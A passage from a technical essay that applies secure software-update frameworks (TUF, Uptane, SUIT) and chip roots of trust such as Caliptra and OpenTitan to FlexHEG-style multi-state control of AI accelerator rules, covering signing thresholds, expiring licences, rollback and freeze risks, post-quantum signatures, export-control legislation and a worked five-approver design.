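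TUF's threshold check is much the same, but it counts distinct keys, whereas the pseudocode counts distinct names, so if someone mistakenly listed the same key under two names, its holder could sign twice. The pseudocode never accepts a file without at least one valid signature, so it avoids the flaw in go-tuf, which accepted a threshold of zero.

A TUF client also checks the version number, the expiry date and which role has signed. The pseudocode has none of these checks because it only illustrates approval by several parties. The FlexHEG reports cover versions and lifetimes elsewhere. For rollback protection, a version number kept in secure memory would stop a chip from loading older firmware, and each update would specify its own lifetime. The chip would have to read the version and lifetime from inside the signed file, because the data centre operator could change them in a separate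 unsigned file without invalidating any signatures.

The pseudocode also has no field for the type of device. If the same approvers governed several chip models, an operator could install a ruleset on a model it was never tested on, and every signature would still be valid. Uptane prevents this with a hardware identifier.

The program also doesn't determine which threshold applies, since k is one of its inputs. Some other part of the firmware has to decide whether a file is a minor change or a full update. If an attacker could pass off a full update as a minor change, the update would need fewer signatures. In TUF, the signed part of each metadata file includes the file's type, which prevents this kind of confusion.

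The approvers would sign a compiled file, which they could not read directly. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests publishing the source code so that a chip's owner can compile the firmware. Each approver could do the same before signing.

### Different thresholds and new signers

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the threshold could depend on the type of change. Updating the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range. For example, four of five approvers might have to sign new firmware, but three could set the largest permitted training run anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A thief with three keys could then move the limit within that range but not remove it. The nearest equivalent in TUF is a delegated role with its own keys and threshold. But TUF restricts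 such a role only by file name, so the guarantee processor would also have to check the value itself.

An update could also change who approves later updates or how many approvers must sign. The pseudocode checks such an update only against the old list of signers. TUF also checks that the new signers can sign. Without that check, the approvers could accidentally hand control to keys that nobody can use.

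The proposal also has no separate root role. If three of five approvers could change both the rules and the list of approvers, those three could expel the other two. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asks for "a quorum to change the quorum". Requiring more approvals to change the list than to change ordinary rules would make such a takeover harder.

Chips that miss an update could also have trouble installing later ones. Suppose an update needs signatures from four of five signers, and version 8 replaces two of them. A chip still running version 7 recognises only three of version 9's signers, so it rejects the update. It has to install version 8 first, even if version 8 has expired. A TUF client avoids this by working through the old root files without installing any old software. FlexHEG would need a similar method for chips that had spent a year in storage.

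### Licences that force operators to update

An operator who dislikes a new ruleset can decline to install it. This matters little if states use the chips only for attestation, meaning signed proof of what a chip is running, because the proof would identify the ruleset. Other states could see that a data centre was still using version 7 and respond. But if the chips themselves are supposed to enforce the new rules, voluntary updates are not enough.

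Petrie and Aarne's solution is an operating licence that expires and specifies the oldest firmware version a chip may run. The guarantee processor stops the chip if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows. Suppose a chip receives a 90-day licence on 1 January that permits version 7, and the approvers release version 8 the next day. The operator can keep using version 7 until the end of March, but then the chip needs a new licence, which will require version 8. According to Petrie and colleagues, refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block any shutdown command.

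Like TUF's timestamp, the licence expires and helps a device recognise that it is out of date. When a timestamp expires, TUF leaves the response to the surrounding software, while a FlexHEG chip would stop working when its licence expired. A licence signer could also require a version that did not exist, which would stop every chip that loaded the licence. This would have much the same effect as a fast-forward attack.

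Shorter licence periods bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a connection that carries data in only one direction. A data centre cut off from the internet could then receive frequent licences without risking a data leak through the same connection.

The chip also needs to measure how long it has run. It could use a protected clock or count its own processing cycles. With a cycle counter, however, an operator could leave chips idle and use the saved time later to run them under old rules.

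Licences also allow more selective control than rulesets. A ruleset would normally be the same for everyone, but a licence can apply to a single device, so whoever signs licences could shut down one company's chips by refusing to sign. How easily they could do this depends on how many signatures a licence needs. With five states as signers, any one of them could stop a chip if all five had to sign, but all five would have to refuse if one signature were enough.

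### An agreement between states

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement that they think could work internationally. Every approver must sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a limited time, such as three months, and the chip then locks down unless its operator has installed a newer one. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset. Because the ruleset itself has an expiry date, the arrangement does not need a separate licence to force updates. The first rulesets might last only a month so that the approvers could correct mistakes quickly.

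Requiring every approver to sign makes it hard for one group of states to use the rules against another. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers tends to weaken the rules and slow negotiations, so smaller states could share a single seat.

The main alternative is to give each state a number of votes and require k of the n total votes to approve a change. Aarne and Petrie warn that states could then collude against one that lacked the votes to block them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses. They say that a state needs n−k votes to block a change, but it actually needs n−k+1. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a state that had negotiated for 33 votes, thinking this gave it a veto, could still lose to the other 67, because it would need 34 to block them.

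### Hostages and secret extensions

If the approvers fail to agree on a new ruleset before the old one expires, and nobody extends the old one, every chip locks down. An approver could use this threat to demand concessions. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules would have even more to gain, because its own chips would keep running while its rivals' chips stopped. Aarne and Petrie propose extensions that need fewer signatures, so that no single approver can force a lockdown.

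Extensions create a new way to cheat. Suppose three approvers learn of a serious danger and all sign a stricter ruleset, version 8. One of them then secretly signs an extension of version 7 and uses it in some of its own data centres. If an extension needs only one signature, the chips there accept it and cannot detect that version 8 exists. The approver has used equivocation to freeze its own chips on the old rules. Expiry dates normally limit how long a freeze can last, but here the approver can postpone the expiry date.

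Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

With a majority rule, two approvers could still work together to make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie observe that some people might welcome this leverage, since a group could use it to insist on higher safety standards or a fairer share of AI's benefits. One could even argue that every approver should have a veto, because AI development affects everyone and should continue only if all the main parties consent.

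Chips could also attest to their firmware version, with rollback protection to stop them from returning to version 7. Other states could then demand proof that every known chip had installed version 8. But a cheating state might claim that chips it had moved to a secret data centre were lost in transit. Rollback protection also gives states a reason to delay, because once the others have installed version 8 they cannot go back, and a state that waits becomes the only one able to break the new rules.

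Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that would number or date every statement and refuse to sign two with conflicting lifetimes. They leave the details to further research. One difficulty would be backing up the keys. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends keeping copies of licence-signing keys in several places, because chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy. But two devices with the same key could sign conflicting statements unless they shared a record of what each had signed.

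TUF does not prevent double signing either. If chips accepted only extensions recorded in a transparency log, an approver could still double-sign, but the other approvers would be able to see it.

### Baseline rulesets and ratchets

When its ruleset expires, a chip could revert to a permanent baseline ruleset instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a cluster of chips too small to be dangerous. The chips would have to confirm the size of the cluster and check that its outside connection was too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. The baseline might also permanently allow tasks that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a particular AI model with safeguards in place.

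A failure to agree would then do less harm, and extensions might become unnecessary. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

The approvers could not force operators to install corrections to the baseline, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chip. An operator could exploit the loophole by deliberately letting the current ruleset expire. It is also hard to choose how strict the baseline should be, because a generous one would undermine the main rules and a strict one would almost be a lockdown. TUF has no permanently acceptable fallback.

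A ratchet would also limit the approvers, by letting them only loosen the rules. The simplest way to do this is to make updates voluntary, since operators will install only those that give them more freedom. After a serious AI accident, states might introduce new chips that blocked all large computations, then gradually add exceptions for work they considered safe. Chips used for research could be set not to share advanced models with chips running older firmware, which would give operators a reason to update. But nobody could force an operator to install a security fix. As algorithms improved, computations small enough to be allowed from the start might become dangerous.

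Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious scheme in which some updates would permanently rule out certain kinds of future rules, such as a requirement for chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Doing so would require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update and a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or "phoning home". TUF doesn't help with this because it checks who signed a file without examining what the file does.

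### Updates every ten minutes

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed renewing the rules through regular broadcasts signed by several parties. In his 2025 talk, Dalrymple said it should be possible to update them "every 10 minutes maybe", partly to respond to an AI emergency. States could not update the rules that often if they had to negotiate every change and sign it with offline keys.

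A chip could still receive a message every ten minutes if most messages only confirmed the existing rules. A server with an online key could sign these confirmations, as TUF's timestamp role does, while people with offline keys approved any changes. But in an emergency, somebody would have to approve a new rule within minutes. The approvers could sign emergency rules in advance or authorise a small group to tighten one setting. Whoever could release those rules might be able to halt data centres around the world.

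Sending a new ruleset to every chip within ten minutes would also leave no time for the staged releases that CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues left open how chips could recover from a faulty update without weakening security, a question that becomes more important as updates arrive faster.

### Later designs and criticism

Petrie's work on off-switches uses licences that don't rely on a clock. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each control an essential function. A block generates a random 128-bit number, and the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Each licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. To bypass the licences, an attacker would have to disable most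 of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip.

This design gives strong protection against replayed licences, but recovering from a stolen key would be difficult. The public keys are built into the circuit, so nobody can replace them the way TUF's root role allows. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. The signing would also have to be automatic, because offline keys could not keep up with the volume. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day.

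*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes licences that specify an AI model, an amount of computation and a period of time. People would decide whether to issue each licence, and the chip would enforce it without contacting anyone. According to the paper, the real authority lies in the signing key, but the hardware would limit how much computation any single licence could authorise, even if someone stole the key.

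A chip need not stop completely when its ruleset expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for offering only on-or-off control and argues for continuous adjustment. If chips slowed down gradually after expiry, approvers would have more time to agree, and threatening to withhold a signature would be less effective.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses how close 20 proposed mechanisms are to practical use. It places FlexHEG's system for verifying claims in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use and does not test the update process. Ansari also warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

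Ansari gives a still lower rating, "speculative", to joint control of training runs by several parties, including through FlexHEG licences signed by groups of governments. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys, or what would happen if one did not respond. Aarne and Petrie's extensions partly answer the last question. Signing by several parties already works for software, as with Sigstore's five key holders, but those key holders are not rival states with reasons to obstruct each other.

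Time is another obstacle. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

Aarne and Petrie themselves suspect that states would be better off verifying each other's compliance than enforcing a shared ruleset on every chip. In their simple model, two states choose whether to keep an agreement or break it and race to develop AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, keeping the agreement is the better choice when W × (1−d) × p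 < 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds if p is below about 74%.

Under a verification agreement, the other state can respond as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps p close to 50%. Under an enforced ruleset, a state that finds a way around the rules can build a lead while its rival's chips are still bound by them. But the result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, p has to stay below about 56%.

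IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also argues for verification, which could let developers prove that a model had passed certain safety tests without revealing confidential information. A system used only for verification would not need forced updates or extensions, so approvers could not shut down chips by withholding a signature. But firmware on the chip would still produce the proofs, so a state that could get malicious firmware signed could fake them.

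## What existing AI chips can check before accepting an update

FlexHEG would add a new processor to the AI chip, but data-centre accelerators already contain small processors that control which firmware may run. Chip makers included them to block attackers' code, not to enforce rules against the chip's owner. These processors can do some of the checks in TUF, mainly those on signatures and version numbers.

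### Secure boot on NVIDIA's accelerators

An accelerator loads its firmware from memory that an attacker may have altered. Secure boot guards against this with a chain of trust, in which each program checks the next one's signature before starting it. Nothing can check the first program, so the manufacturer fixes it in the silicon, where nobody can change it. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a dedicated security processor on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips starts from read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip and sets up a chain of trust before any other firmware runs.

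NVIDIA also limits rollback for operators who use its Secure AI features. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, those with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. NVIDIA describes this as a limit on what it supports, so it is unclear whether the chip itself would block the older firmware.

The chips also support attestation. A verifier sends a random number (a nonce), and the chip signs a report containing the nonce and hashes of its firmware. The nonce shows that the report is new. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns, including the hardware model, whether secure boot is on, and whether firmware versions match NVIDIA's reference files. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the report covers the chip's fuses and firmware but does not directly check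 the driver, the program on the host computer that controls the chip. An operator might therefore be able to remove a rule from the driver without changing the chip's report.

### Caliptra's two signers

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that all its other security checks depend on. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A company's support for the design does not show which of its accelerators contain it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the draft specification for version 2.1, gives the block's expected area as less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

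Both the vendor that makes the chip and the owner that buys it, such as a cloud company, must sign Caliptra's firmware. At start-up, the ROM hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The ROM then confirms that the vendor's current key has not been revoked, verifies both signatures, and checks each part of the firmware against a signed list of hashes. Finally, it checks that the firmware's version number is at least the minimum stored in other fuses.

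Owners can store a hash of their keys in fuses after buying the chip. If they don't, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file, so anyone with vendor-signed firmware can add their own key and sign as the owner. The chip includes the owner's key in its attestation, which lets a remote verifier detect a wrong key.

This arrangement resembles a TUF threshold of two out of two, except that each signature must come from a particular party. Neither the vendor nor the owner can approve firmware alone. That suits a cloud company that wants to test firmware before using it. For chip rules, however, it would give a veto to the data centre operator, whom the rules are supposed to bind.

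Caliptra also cannot count the signatures of five states. The states could count their approvals and ask the vendor to sign the result, but the chip would then rely on the vendor to sign only a correct count.

### Revoking and replacing keys

The vendor's list can contain four keys for ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. Each firmware file also carries a second vendor signature made with a post-quantum method, which should resist attack by quantum computers. The list has four more keys for that signature if the method is ML-DSA, or 32 if it is LMS.

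To revoke a stolen key, somebody changes its fuse from 0 to 1, and the vendor signs later firmware with another key on the list. The thief cannot change the fuse back. But somebody has to change the fuse on every chip, and an operator who wanted to keep using firmware signed with the stolen key would have a reason to leave it unchanged. The specification requires chip designers to control who may change fuses but lets them choose how.

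The manufacturer fixes the hash of the vendor's list of keys at the factory, so the vendor can remove keys but cannot add any. TUF's root role can do both. If a group of states took the vendor's place, it could not add a new member's key to chips already in use, or replace a member's key once that member's spare keys had run out.

### Counting versions with fuses

Caliptra rejects firmware whose version number is below the minimum in its fuses, even if the signatures are valid. Each increase in the minimum uses up one fuse bit. The counter for Caliptra's own firmware has 128 bits, and according to the specification, vendors are expected to raise the minimum sparingly. If every update raised it, the counter would run out in ten years and eight months with monthly updates, or in less than a day with updates every ten minutes, the interval Dalrymple suggested for FlexHEG.

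A ruleset stored as a separate component might have far fewer steps. The example configuration in CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives each such component eight, which would last two years with a new ruleset every three months. After that, the chip would still enforce the highest minimum but could no longer distinguish between newer rulesets.

The vendor can save steps by raising the minimum version less often than it releases new versions. In the specification's example, a component is at version 10 while the minimum is 7, so the chip can still return to versions 7, 8 or 9. The approvers of chip rules could test a new ruleset before raising the minimum, but any operator could return to the old rules until they did.

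If a chip stores its minimum version number in fuses, setting that number too high is a permanent mistake. If someone signed firmware that raised the minimum to its highest possible value, every later version would have to carry that same number, and the chip could not detect a rollback among them. TUF recovers from a fast-forward attack by deleting stored version numbers, which is impossible with fuses. For one of its counters, Caliptra has a separate fuse setting that caps the version number a signed file may declare.

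A fuse can also switch off rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance says manufacturers must never set the fuse on production devices and recommends that the ROM enforce this.

### OpenTitan and changes of ownership

OpenTitan, another open design for a root of trust, divides authority differently. Its ROM contains public keys for checking the first program in the chain of trust. The chip's maker, called the silicon creator, gives the chip an identity. A buyer can then install its own credentials and run code it has signed. The design also keeps two copies of each software component in separate areas of memory, so an update doesn't have to overwrite the working copy. Uptane's designers recommended the same precaution for cars.

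When the chip's owner changes, OpenTitan generates a new owner identity, which the creator's identity endorses. The new owner can also endorse it, but must then keep a record linking the two identities in case the creator revokes a certificate.

The Open Compute Project requires secure boot to permit "complete transfer of ownership or control of the device", and gives the example of a customer's keys invalidating the supplier's. This protects buyers from a supplier that goes out of business or turns hostile. On a governed chip, the same feature could let a buyer remove the approvers' keys, so the approvers would need keys that remain valid after every sale.

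### What a full TUF client would need

The table compares TUF's requirements with Caliptra, whose public specification is detailed enough to check.

| Requirement | What Caliptra has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for metadata | Memory elsewhere on the chip or computer | Software to fetch and manage the metadata |
| Secure version counters | One-way fuses | Enough steps for frequent timestamps |
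| Trustworthy clock | No time check at start-up | A clock or a substitute |
| Replaceable root keys | Replaceable owner keys and revocable vendor keys | A way to add vendor keys |
| Signature threshold | One vendor and one owner | Counting k of n signers |

Storage is the easiest requirement to meet. Signatures protect the metadata from alteration, so the chip can keep it in ordinary memory as long as the latest version numbers are stored somewhere the operator cannot rewrite. Fuses could hold the version number of a root file that changed once a year. A timestamp file that changed daily would use up a 128-step fuse counter in about four months, so its version number would need secure memory that the chip could rewrite.

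The lack of a clock is more serious. Caliptra's firmware files contain start and end dates, but Caliptra only copies them into the certificates it issues. None of its 12 verification steps compares a date with the current time. A chip will accept old firmware as long as the version number is high enough, which leaves it vulnerable to a freeze attack. Even Uptane's partial verification includes an expiry check.

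The nonce in an attestation proves to the verifier that the attestation is fresh, but it does not prove to the chip that an update is current. For that, the chip would have to generate its own random number and wait for a signed reply, as in Petrie's off-switch licences. Caliptra already has a random number generator, so this would mainly require new firmware and a service to send the replies.

Attestation can reveal some past behaviour. Caliptra keeps a running hash of all the firmware it has loaded since it was last fully powered on. If an operator switched from version A to B and then to C without powering off the chip, a verifier could tell that B had run. But the record is lost when the chip loses power. An operator could run an old ruleset overnight, power the chip off, start it again with the new ruleset, and pass an inspection in the morning.

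Caliptra also protects against fewer physical attacks than chip rules would require. It is designed to resist attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use, but not those who open its packaging. Its designers also acknowledge that someone with physical access can easily block updates.

The SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, developed an update manifest that is a simpler model than TUF. It is for devices that may have too little memory for several layers of metadata. One signed manifest lists the device model, the new firmware's hash, a sequence number and installation instructions. The device rejects a manifest for the wrong model or with an older sequence number. Publishers can require more than one party's signature.

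SUIT would add a check on the type of device, which FlexHEG's pseudocode lacks, and it would fit hardware like Caliptra more easily than TUF would. But expiry dates are optional in SUIT, and it has no timestamp role. An operator who withheld the latest manifest could keep a chip on its old rules indefinitely unless something else, such as a licence, expired.

### Signature methods that must outlast the chip

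The ROM permanently sets both the code that runs first and the method for checking signatures. If someone finds a way to calculate private keys from public ones, they can sign any firmware, and a threshold won't help if every key uses the same method. A signed update cannot safely repair the problem, because the chip would have to check that update with the broken method.

Old RSA keys show how this can happen. An RSA public key contains a very large number, and anyone who can factor it into its two primes can work out the private key. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit test number. The previous record had stood for just over two weeks (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures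 from 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. A publisher can easily switch to longer keys, but a device whose ROM accepts only 1024-bit keys can't verify updates signed with them.

Newer methods may also have a limited life. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the weaknesses concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which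 would include ECDSA.

The US National Security Agency had already responded on 2 December by urging operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant methods faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told them to decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

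Caliptra has prepared for this by combining ECDSA with a post-quantum signature. A 2025 roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ML-DSA as a feature of version 2.0. The new signatures are much larger:

| Method | Public key | Signature | Five signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 480 bytes |
| LMS, as used in Caliptra | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 8,100 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 23,135 bytes |

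Even five ML-DSA signatures would add only about 23 KB to an update. Large public keys don't take up extra fuse space, because Caliptra's fuses hold a single 48-byte hash that covers the vendor's whole list of keys.

The security of LMS relies only on the strength of a hash function, but each LMS key can sign a limited number of times. In Caliptra's version the limit is 32,768, which a signer producing one signature every ten minutes would reach in about seven and a half months. LMS therefore suits occasional rulesets better than frequent timestamps. A signer must also keep a reliable record of which parts of the key it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

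ML-DSA has no such limit, but it relies on newer mathematics involving lattices. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, separate from the weaknesses announced in December. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is far from practical. It would take many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA. But the group expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest possible security level, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace.

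Caliptra follows the first two recommendations when it pairs ECDSA with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. It can follow the third only in part, because a fuse setting selects LMS or ML-DSA but nobody can add a new method to the ROM. If the December weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the pair's security may depend on ML-DSA alone. LMS with ML-DSA might be a safer pair for a chip that must enforce rules for many years, but Caliptra does not offer it.

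### Location checks and proposed US law

By early December 2026, no chip maker had announced an accelerator that accepts rules about permitted computation from governments or other outside bodies. The proposal closest to becoming law is location verification, which would help the United States enforce its export controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* says large-scale smuggling undermines those controls.

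One way to check a chip's location is for a server at a known site to send it a random number and time how long the chip takes to return it signed. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it on a computer near the server. It also depends on the update channel being secure, because malicious firmware could misuse the key.

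The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to use some method of detecting smuggled chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic inspections would count as one. The department could therefore comply without requiring any change to the chips. The bill also deals with the location of chips rather than what they compute.

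Legislators may add the act to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of that bill by mid-October. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of measures restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not agreed on a final text.

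The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

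NVIDIA has objected more strongly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that NVIDIA chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. This is a good argument against a shutdown command protected by a single key. It applies less to location checks, because a server that receives a signed reply gains no control over the chip.

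## Applying TUF and Uptane to chip rules: a worked design

The following design is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It combines parts of TUF, Uptane and FlexHEG to explore how well they would work together on AI chips. Five states, A to E, act as approvers and jointly run a technical office that maintains the servers. Each chip has a guarantee processor with a reliable clock and secure, rewritable memory, which is more than Caliptra provides.

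### Who signs what

| Role | Who holds the keys | What they sign | Signatures needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The approvers | Every role's keys and thresholds | 4 of 5 | One year |
| Targets | The approvers' rule authors | Catalogue of approved rulesets and firmware | 4 of 5 | One year, but 90 days for each ruleset |
| Extension, delegated by targets | The approvers, with separate keys | More time for the current ruleset | 3 of 5 | Up to 90 days |
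| Snapshot | The office, offline | Which rules and firmware belong together | 2 of 3 | 30 days |
| Timestamp | The office, online | Which snapshot is newest | 1 of 1 | Seven days |
| Director | The office, online | Which ruleset each site should use | 1 of 1 | Seven days |

The approvers hold the root keys because the root file determines who can do everything else. Four of the five must sign a new root file, so no single approver can stop the others from replacing a stolen key. This also means that four approvers could expel the fifth. Requiring all five signatures would prevent that, but it would let any approver block the replacement of a key, even one that the approver had leaked.

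Each approver appoints a team of rule authors, which holds one of the five targets keys. The teams write the rulesets together and sign a catalogue of those they approve. They can delegate narrower tasks, such as writing firmware, to chip makers. Uptane can limit a delegation to certain types of hardware, so each maker can sign only for its own models. Because the firmware enforces the rules, both the maker and four of the teams must sign it. The teams could also let a safety institute adjust a limit within a fixed range.

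The snapshot ensures that a chip uses compatible versions of the rules and firmware. Suppose ruleset 13 counts operations in a way that only firmware 8 supports. A chip that ran ruleset 13 with firmware 7 might miscount and allow a training run that it should have blocked.

The timestamp server signs a freshness statement every day, and each statement expires after seven days. In TUF, an expired timestamp only stops the device from updating. In this design, a chip without a current statement also saves its work and accepts no new jobs until it receives a new statement. It does the same if its ruleset expires.

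The Director can assign only rulesets that are already in the catalogue. Uptane's deployment guide describes how, for cars, the Director can get around this limit by sending settings that have no offline signature. The guide warns that an intruder could use such settings to misconfigure an ECU. The chip design forbids them.

The catalogue also sorts sites into classes, such as research and public services, and lists which rulesets each class may use. If a chip receives no valid assignment, it uses the default for its class, so an intruder on the Director can't stop chips by withholding assignments. The default has to be the strictest ruleset for the class, or operators would discard their assignments to get looser rules.

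### Why every chip checks for itself

In a data centre, a server in each rack would do the job of a car's Primary, fetching updates and passing them on. Uptane assumes that an attacker may control the Primary or a Secondary in a car, but not both. But a data centre operator controls the rack server from the start and also has physical access to the guarantee processors.

Each guarantee processor performs full verification, because with only partial verification an operator with the Director's stolen key could give the chips any rules. Cars skip full verification where their processors are weak or their internal networks are slow, but neither problem should arise here. A routine rule change needs about ten signatures: four on the catalogue, two on the snapshot, one on the timestamp and three from the Director, which signs its own targets, snapshot and timestamp files. Even with ML-DSA-87,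 which has the largest signatures that Caliptra supports, they total only about 46 KB.

The rack server can still drop messages, including the signed reports that give each chip's ruleset version. The Director keeps an inventory of these reports, and if a chip's reports stop arriving for long enough, that should prompt an inspection. Uptane advises carmakers to let automated processes add records to this inventory but not change or delete them, so that an intruder can't tamper with the history.

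### From version 12 to version 13

Version 12 takes effect on 1 January and expires on 1 April. In February, researchers discover that developers can evade its limit on training runs by splitting one run across several sites. The rule authors draft version 13 to close the loophole, and each team tests it on its own chips.

On 1 March, the teams from A, B, C and D sign a new catalogue, while E's team refuses. The catalogue lists version 13's hash, the chip models and firmware it works with, and its expiry date, 30 May. It also gives version 12 a withdrawal date of 15 March, which leaves two weeks for a trial. Uptane recommends removing obsolete images from the catalogue promptly so that an intruder who controls the Director can't choose them. A withdrawal date has the same effect without a second round of signing.

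The office records the catalogue in a public log, signs a snapshot that includes it, and begins signing freshness statements for that snapshot. On 2 March, the Director assigns version 13 to 1% of the chips, spread across all five states. The trial goes well, and on 8 March the Director assigns it to the rest.

When a guarantee processor receives the update from its rack server, it takes these steps:

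1. It updates its root file, then checks that the freshness statement is current and no older than the last one it accepted.
2. It checks that the statement matches the snapshot and that the snapshot matches the catalogue.
3. It counts valid signatures from four different teams on the catalogue and checks the proof that the catalogue is in the log.
4. It checks that the Director's assignment names this chip, and that the ruleset's hash, chip model and release counter match the catalogue.
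5. It confirms that the release counter is higher than the stored one, loads version 13 alongside version 12, and tries it. If the trial succeeds, it switches over and raises the stored counter.

The chip then signs a report that it is running version 13, which the rack server should forward to the Director.

### Blocking a change or an extension

Suppose D's team also refuses to sign. Version 13 then has only three signatures, so it fails. Any two approvers can block a change this way. A, B and C can instead extend version 12 by 90 days, to 30 June. Blocking an extension takes three approvers, because an extension needs three signatures and only two approvers would be left to sign. If three approvers refuse to sign either document, every chip stops on 1 April.

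Three approvers who like the current rules can keep extending them indefinitely, since any two of them can block a replacement. A cap on the number of extensions would prevent this. But once the cap was reached, any two approvers could shut down every chip by refusing to sign a new ruleset.

Aarne and Petrie's secret extension is still possible. For example, four approvers could sign version 13 while three sign an extension of version 12 for use in a few of their own data centres. That takes seven signatures from only five approvers, so at least two (4 + 3 − 5) must have signed both. In general, if k of n approvers must sign a change and e must sign an extension, at least k + e − n must sign both. The table compares some choices for five approvers.

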